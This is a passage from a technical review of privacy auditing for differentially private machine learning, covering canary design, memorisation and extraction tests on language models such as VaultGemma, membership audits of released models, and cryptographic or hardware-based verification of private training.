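The auditor fits one bell curve to the canaries that were left out and another to those in the training data. The auditor then reports the smallest epsilon consistent with both curves, allowing for sampling error in their means and variances. On CIFAR-10 with a proven epsilon of 8, this method gave about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.3 for the original method. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it detected privacy violations that the earlier one-run audits missed.

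The model of the scores depends on two assumptions. The first is that the canary's gradient has length C at every step, which the auditor can guarantee by inserting the gradient directly. The second is that the ordinary examples contribute nothing in the canary's direction, which Agrawal and colleagues checked only by experiment. But with these canaries, better statistics alone doubled the bound, so interference probably caused only a small part of the white-box gap.

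### Canaries that stay out of each other's way

Black-box auditors can't assign each canary its own model weight. They have to choose real inputs, and similar inputs change the model in similar ways. If two canaries are both pictures of a cat labelled "truck", training on one lowers the model's error on the other, so the other may look like it was in the training data when it wasn't.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, work out this effect exactly for least-squares regression. Adding a canary with features x₁ changes the error on another canary, with features x₂, by an amount proportional to

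x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂,

where K = XᵀX and the rows of X are the features of the ordinary training examples. The interference vanishes when this product is zero. The last layer of a neural network also fits a linear function, so the same condition can guide the design of canaries for deep models, with the network's internal representation of each picture in place of its raw features.

The IBIS method starts by picking training examples that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on the scores of those already picked. It then gradually adjusts the images to make them easier to detect, with a penalty for overlapping representations. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the resulting canaries interfered with each other less than earlier designs did and gave higher estimates of leakage. They also took up to 100 times less computation to make. Some earlier methods retrain the model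 every time they adjust the canaries, which can cancel out the computation saved by auditing in one run.

### Auditing language models

Canary design also made a large difference for language models. Developers had often tested for memorisation by planting sequences of random tokens, and concluded that their models memorised little. Panda and colleagues argue that random tokens make poor canaries. They instead use ordinary text followed by one token that is very rare in the training data, which the model is unlikely to predict unless it has seen the canary. They planted 1,000 of these canaries in a fine-tuning dataset of 36 million tokens. In a small Qwen model trained without privacy, an attacker could detect 49.6% of the new canaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% of the earlier type.

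The new canaries gave an empirical epsilon of about 1 for a model fine-tuned with a proven epsilon of 4. The auditor needed only the model's error on each canary, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Panda and colleagues believe this was the first useful audit of a language model without extra models, inserted gradients or access to intermediate steps.

A rare token may be easy to spot but hard to learn when fine-tuning changes only a small number of weights. LoRA, a popular method of this kind, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate canaries for LoRA using a language model set to a high temperature, which makes it choose improbable words more often. These canaries are odd but still resemble real text. In tests on a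 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on Enron emails, they gave stronger signals than earlier types, including ones built from rare pairs of tokens. The main experiments used models without DP and estimated mu as a measure of memorisation, so they show that the canaries are sensitive but do not test a privacy claim.

Because the canaries are synthetic, an auditor can repeat them in the training data without exposing anyone's data. Repeated canaries are easier to detect, but the audit then tests the weaker guarantee for a group of records. Detecting a repeated canary easily would therefore not refute a claim about single examples.

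Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition affects extraction. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. The attacker then gave the model the text that came before the address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. Without differential privacy, the success rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 16.4% at five copies to 94.7% at twenty. To check that repetition was the cause, they also planted the same 50 canaries in Gemma 2 2B at different frequencies. The attacker recovered none at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten.

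VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with DP, was more resistant, but when the researchers fine-tuned it without DP, the attacker still recovered 45.8% of the canaries that appeared 50 times. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the pretraining data.

When the models were fine-tuned with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even from canaries repeated 50 times. The formal guarantee is far too weak to ensure this, since 50 copies would have a combined epsilon of 250 even if delta were zero. The attack may have failed partly because the private models learned less in general. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy was 47% with DP-SGD and 81% with clipping alone.

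These results are reassuring about extraction, but they are weak evidence about whether the true epsilon was 5. A membership inference attack on the private models did no better than chance at claimed epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, so the tests could not distinguish between those guarantees. Detection and extraction also differed in models without DP, where membership scores poorly predicted which planted records the attacker could extract.

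### The access an auditor needs

All of these audits of epsilon require the auditor to control part of the training data before training starts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies the random choice of which records to include as the key statistical assumption behind both repeated-run and one-run audits. If the records were not chosen at random, a difference in scores between training records and other records could have a cause other than training, such as the records coming from different years.

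The strongest results also require the noisy gradient from every step, which normally only the developer has. A black-box auditor can work from the final model's token probabilities, but still has to plant the canaries in advance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting them in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model the developer will deploy without training a second one. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* points out that if a developer has already pretrained a model without canaries, this kind of audit requires expensive retraining.

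## Can an outsider check a model that has already been released?

Google released the weights of VaultGemma in September 2025, so anyone can attack the model, but outsiders could not plant canaries in its training data.

The technical report, *VaultGemma*, makes an unusually specific claim, with an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, a per-sequence guarantee means that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

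### What extraction tests found

Google tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no match in about a million samples, spread evenly across the sources, even when it allowed 10% of the continuation to differ. Every earlier Gemma model without DP had shown some memorisation on this test.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports a similar test on text that models are more likely to memorise. The test used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, where the first half of each passage is always followed by the same second half.

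| Model | Exact continuation | At most 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. The table suggests that private training reduced memorisation, but the models also differ in other ways. Gemma 2 2B had a similar training recipe but is twice VaultGemma's size, and Llama is the same size as VaultGemma but had a different recipe.

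These results do not refute Google's claim, mainly because the passages are repeated. Five copies have a combined epsilon of 10. Their combined delta is

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + e^(3ε) + e^(4ε)),

or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is a tighter bound than the simple formula for groups gives. At an epsilon of 10, a continuation that the model would otherwise produce once in 100,000 attempts may have a probability of 22%.

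That is enough for fairly predictable passages, but not for random strings. In one published example, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about 10⁻²⁴. With five copies, the guarantee would limit the probability of this completion to roughly delta, or less than one in two million. With ten copies the limit is just under 1%, and with thirteen there is no limit. If the claim is true, the hash probably appeared in ten or more training sequences. This is quite possible, because the Pile contains at least five copies and Google sampled some documents repeatedly. But VaultGemma's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot count the copies.

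An auditor also can't convert an extraction rate into an epsilon without knowing how often the model would have produced the same text without training on it. Diwan and colleagues accept that their findings are consistent with the guarantee. Google's own result has the same limitation, so it is only weak evidence that epsilon is 2.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal audit of VaultGemma. Outsiders also cannot fully recalculate its epsilon, because Google did not disclose the number of sequences, which is needed to calculate the sampling rate. Google did disclose the noise multiplier (0.614), the number of steps (100,000) and the expected batch size (517,989). *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, a note from May 2026, lists other missing details, including the clipping length and the version of the accounting software.

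### Comparing members with non-members

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, from May 2026, proposes a way to audit a finished model. The auditor collects records known to be in the training data and others known to be absent from it, then runs a membership inference attack on both groups. For a language model, the members could be Wikipedia pages older than the model, and the non-members could be text written after its training.

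Nobody randomly assigned these records to be members or non-members, so the two groups may differ in other ways too. Suppose the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. Suppose the training algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same model, so its epsilon is zero. An attacker could still sort many of the books correctly by their vocabulary and topics. If the auditor attributed this success to the model, they would report leakage that doesn't exist.

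To correct for this, the auditor trains a separate classifier to estimate π, the probability that a record is a member given its features alone. Statisticians call this a propensity score. By Bayes' rule, the evidence about a record's membership has two parts:

log-odds of membership = ln[π/(1 − π)] + evidence from the model.

Let π be the probability that a record was in the training data, as judged without the model. An attacker's log-odds of membership after seeing the model are the prior log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), plus the evidence from the model. Under pure DP, that evidence is at most epsilon in either direction. If π is between 0.2 and 0.8 for every record, the prior log-odds are at most ln 4, or 1.39. The simplest correction subtracts this maximum from the measured epsilon. To refute a claimed epsilon of 1, the auditor's guesses would then have to be right about 92% of the time instead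 of 73%.

This global correction is wasteful when most records have a π close to 0.5. A second method discards guesses at random, more often when the features reveal the answer, but this shrinks the sample. In the version for Gaussian DP, the auditor keeps every guess about a record with a π of 0.5, a quarter of those at 0.8 and one in 99 of those at 0.99.

The researchers first tried both corrections on a noisy sum with a known mu of 0.67. As they made the two groups less alike, the uncorrected estimate rose above the true value, while the corrected estimates stayed below it. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and audited it. The non-members were synthetic passages from a second GPT-2 model.

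| Passes through the training data | Lower bound on mu, corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.50–0.58 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67–0.76 | 1.86 |

The ranges cover six ways of estimating π. After 150 passes, the lowest corrected bound means the best attacker in the coin-flip game could be right at least 63% of the time. The uncorrected figure would imply 82%. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected bound was 0.58 to 0.62 when the researchers trained the whole network from scratch, but 0.03 to 0.08 when they trained only the last layer of an existing network. The experiments measured leakage from ordinary training, so they do not show that the method can refute a DP claim. The researchers expect black-box attacks on models trained with DP to give much weaker signals.

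They used separate data to choose the cut-off for their guesses. This avoided a selection bias that Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues found in many earlier audits (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, 2026).

The method fails if the members and non-members have too little in common. In a first attempt on CIFAR-10, the non-members were realistic images from an existing generator, but classifiers could tell them from real photographs so easily that no meaningful bound was possible. When the researchers compared Enron emails with emails from a different collection, the corrected bound was zero.

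A positive result is valid only if the estimates of π do not understate the differences between the groups. If the classifier misses a difference, such as a slight one in formatting, the audit may count it as leakage. A critic can disprove the estimates by building a better classifier, but auditors cannot prove that none exists. The confidence limits also depend on mathematical regularity conditions that auditors cannot check in practice. Near-duplicates, by contrast, can hide real leakage, because the model may respond similarly to a training record and a non-member that closely resembles it.

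In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) argue that using propensity scores to correct for differences between members and non-members can be too conservative when the two groups differ greatly. They instead use the non-members to learn how an attack score depends on a record's features, then predict what the members would have scored if the model had not trained on them. To estimate the error in these predictions, they test the same procedure on non-members that look more like members, and lower the bound to allow for that error. This replaces one unverifiable assumption with another, which is that records with the same features would have the same distribution of scores in both groups if the model had trained on neither.

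### Hashes as ready-made canaries

Some training data contain strings whose distribution the auditor knows exactly. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in code and online discussions. The auditor can generate any number of fake strings in the same format, mix them with the real one, and check whether the real one scores as most familiar to the model. Pythia 12B, an open language model, scored real hashes from its GitHub training data above fake ones 72% of the time. For real hashes it had not trained on, the figure was 51%, which suggests that the fakes were realistic.

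With c candidates per set, pure DP limits the auditor's chance of picking the real string to

e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε).

Using more fakes lets an auditor detect a larger epsilon. An auditor who correctly identified all of 197 real strings could say with 95% confidence that epsilon was at least 4.2 with one fake per string, or at least 7.6 with 31. Rossi and colleagues used 197 strings in tests on small Pythia models that they fine-tuned with DP-SGD. Larger sets gave better bounds when the proven epsilon was high, but smaller sets worked better when it was low because they made the task easier.

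An auditor could try this on VaultGemma without knowing which hashes were in its training data, because absent hashes only weaken the result. But the auditor would again need to know how many sequences contained each hash. The method also tests the guarantee for replacing a record, for which VaultGemma's epsilon could be as high as 4.

### Proving how training was done

Auditing is harder when the trainer may be dishonest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that black-box auditing cannot verify any DP guarantee. A low empirical epsilon may also reflect the choice of tests. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) modified DP-SGD so that a range of existing audits measured an epsilon near zero, although the proven bound stayed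 the same.

A verifier can ask the trainer to prove that it followed the private training procedure, instead of inferring epsilon from the model's behaviour. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, a code that hides the data but prevents the trainer from changing them later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that the trainer clipped each gradient and added the required noise. The proof must also cover the source of the random numbers, since a trainer who could choose the noise could make it ineffective.

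Confidential-DPproof, a system from 2024, does this for DP-SGD. It is slow because the verifier has to check nearly all of the training computation. Bell and colleagues put its running time at about 100 hours for logistic regression on MNIST. Their own method took 3 hours on a laptop processor. It trains in about log₂(n) phases, where n is the number of records, and adds noise only at the end of each phase. The verifier only needs to check that each phase ended close to the minimum of its loss function, not every step within the phase. This check requires one gradient per record. But the privacy proof holds only for convex problems such as logistic regression, so it does not cover neural networks.

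Zero-knowledge proofs can make training a neural network more than 1,000 times slower, even with only 10 million parameters, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026). The paper's alternative relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with and that can certify which program it ran. Only the newest GPUs fully support such protection, and training a language model entirely inside a protected CPU took 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary private training.

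Ge and colleagues therefore split the work. Ordinary GPUs calculate and clip the gradients, while the protected CPU stores the model, adds the noise and recalculates a random sample of the steps to check the GPUs. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large, each with about 355 million parameters, the checks lengthened training by 4.4% to 14.9%.

Random checks reliably catch only frequent cheating. If the CPU checked 5% of steps, it would have a 92% chance of catching a trainer who cheated on 50 steps, but only a 5% chance of catching one who cheated on a single step. Ge and colleagues treat fewer than 50 dishonest steps as tolerable because, in their experiments, this much cheating barely improved the model and caused no measurable extra leakage. However, those attacks were designed to improve accuracy. Under their theorem, a few dishonest steps aimed at one person's record could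 multiply epsilon by a factor of hundreds, so the certificate does not establish the stated epsilon if the trainer wants to leak data.

Even if a developer proves that it clipped gradients and added noise correctly, its privacy accountant may have used the wrong formula. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many programs divide the noisy sum of gradients by an expected batch size calculated from the number of records. Adding a record therefore slightly reduces the noise on every weight. The change is tiny for any one weight, but an attacker may be able to detect it across many weights. In audits of single training steps on small datasets, four implementations, including three based on Opacus, leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance would avoid this problem.

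The largest remaining gap is in verifying the training data. A commitment shows that the trainer did not change the dataset afterwards, but it does not show that the dataset contains the real records in their original form, or that each person's information is in only one record. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reviewed nine systems for certifying models cryptographically and found that Confidential-DPproof was among those that do not protect against forged training data. To rule out forgery, someone would have to compare the committed records with the originals, but the zero-knowledge proof is meant to hide those records from the verifier.
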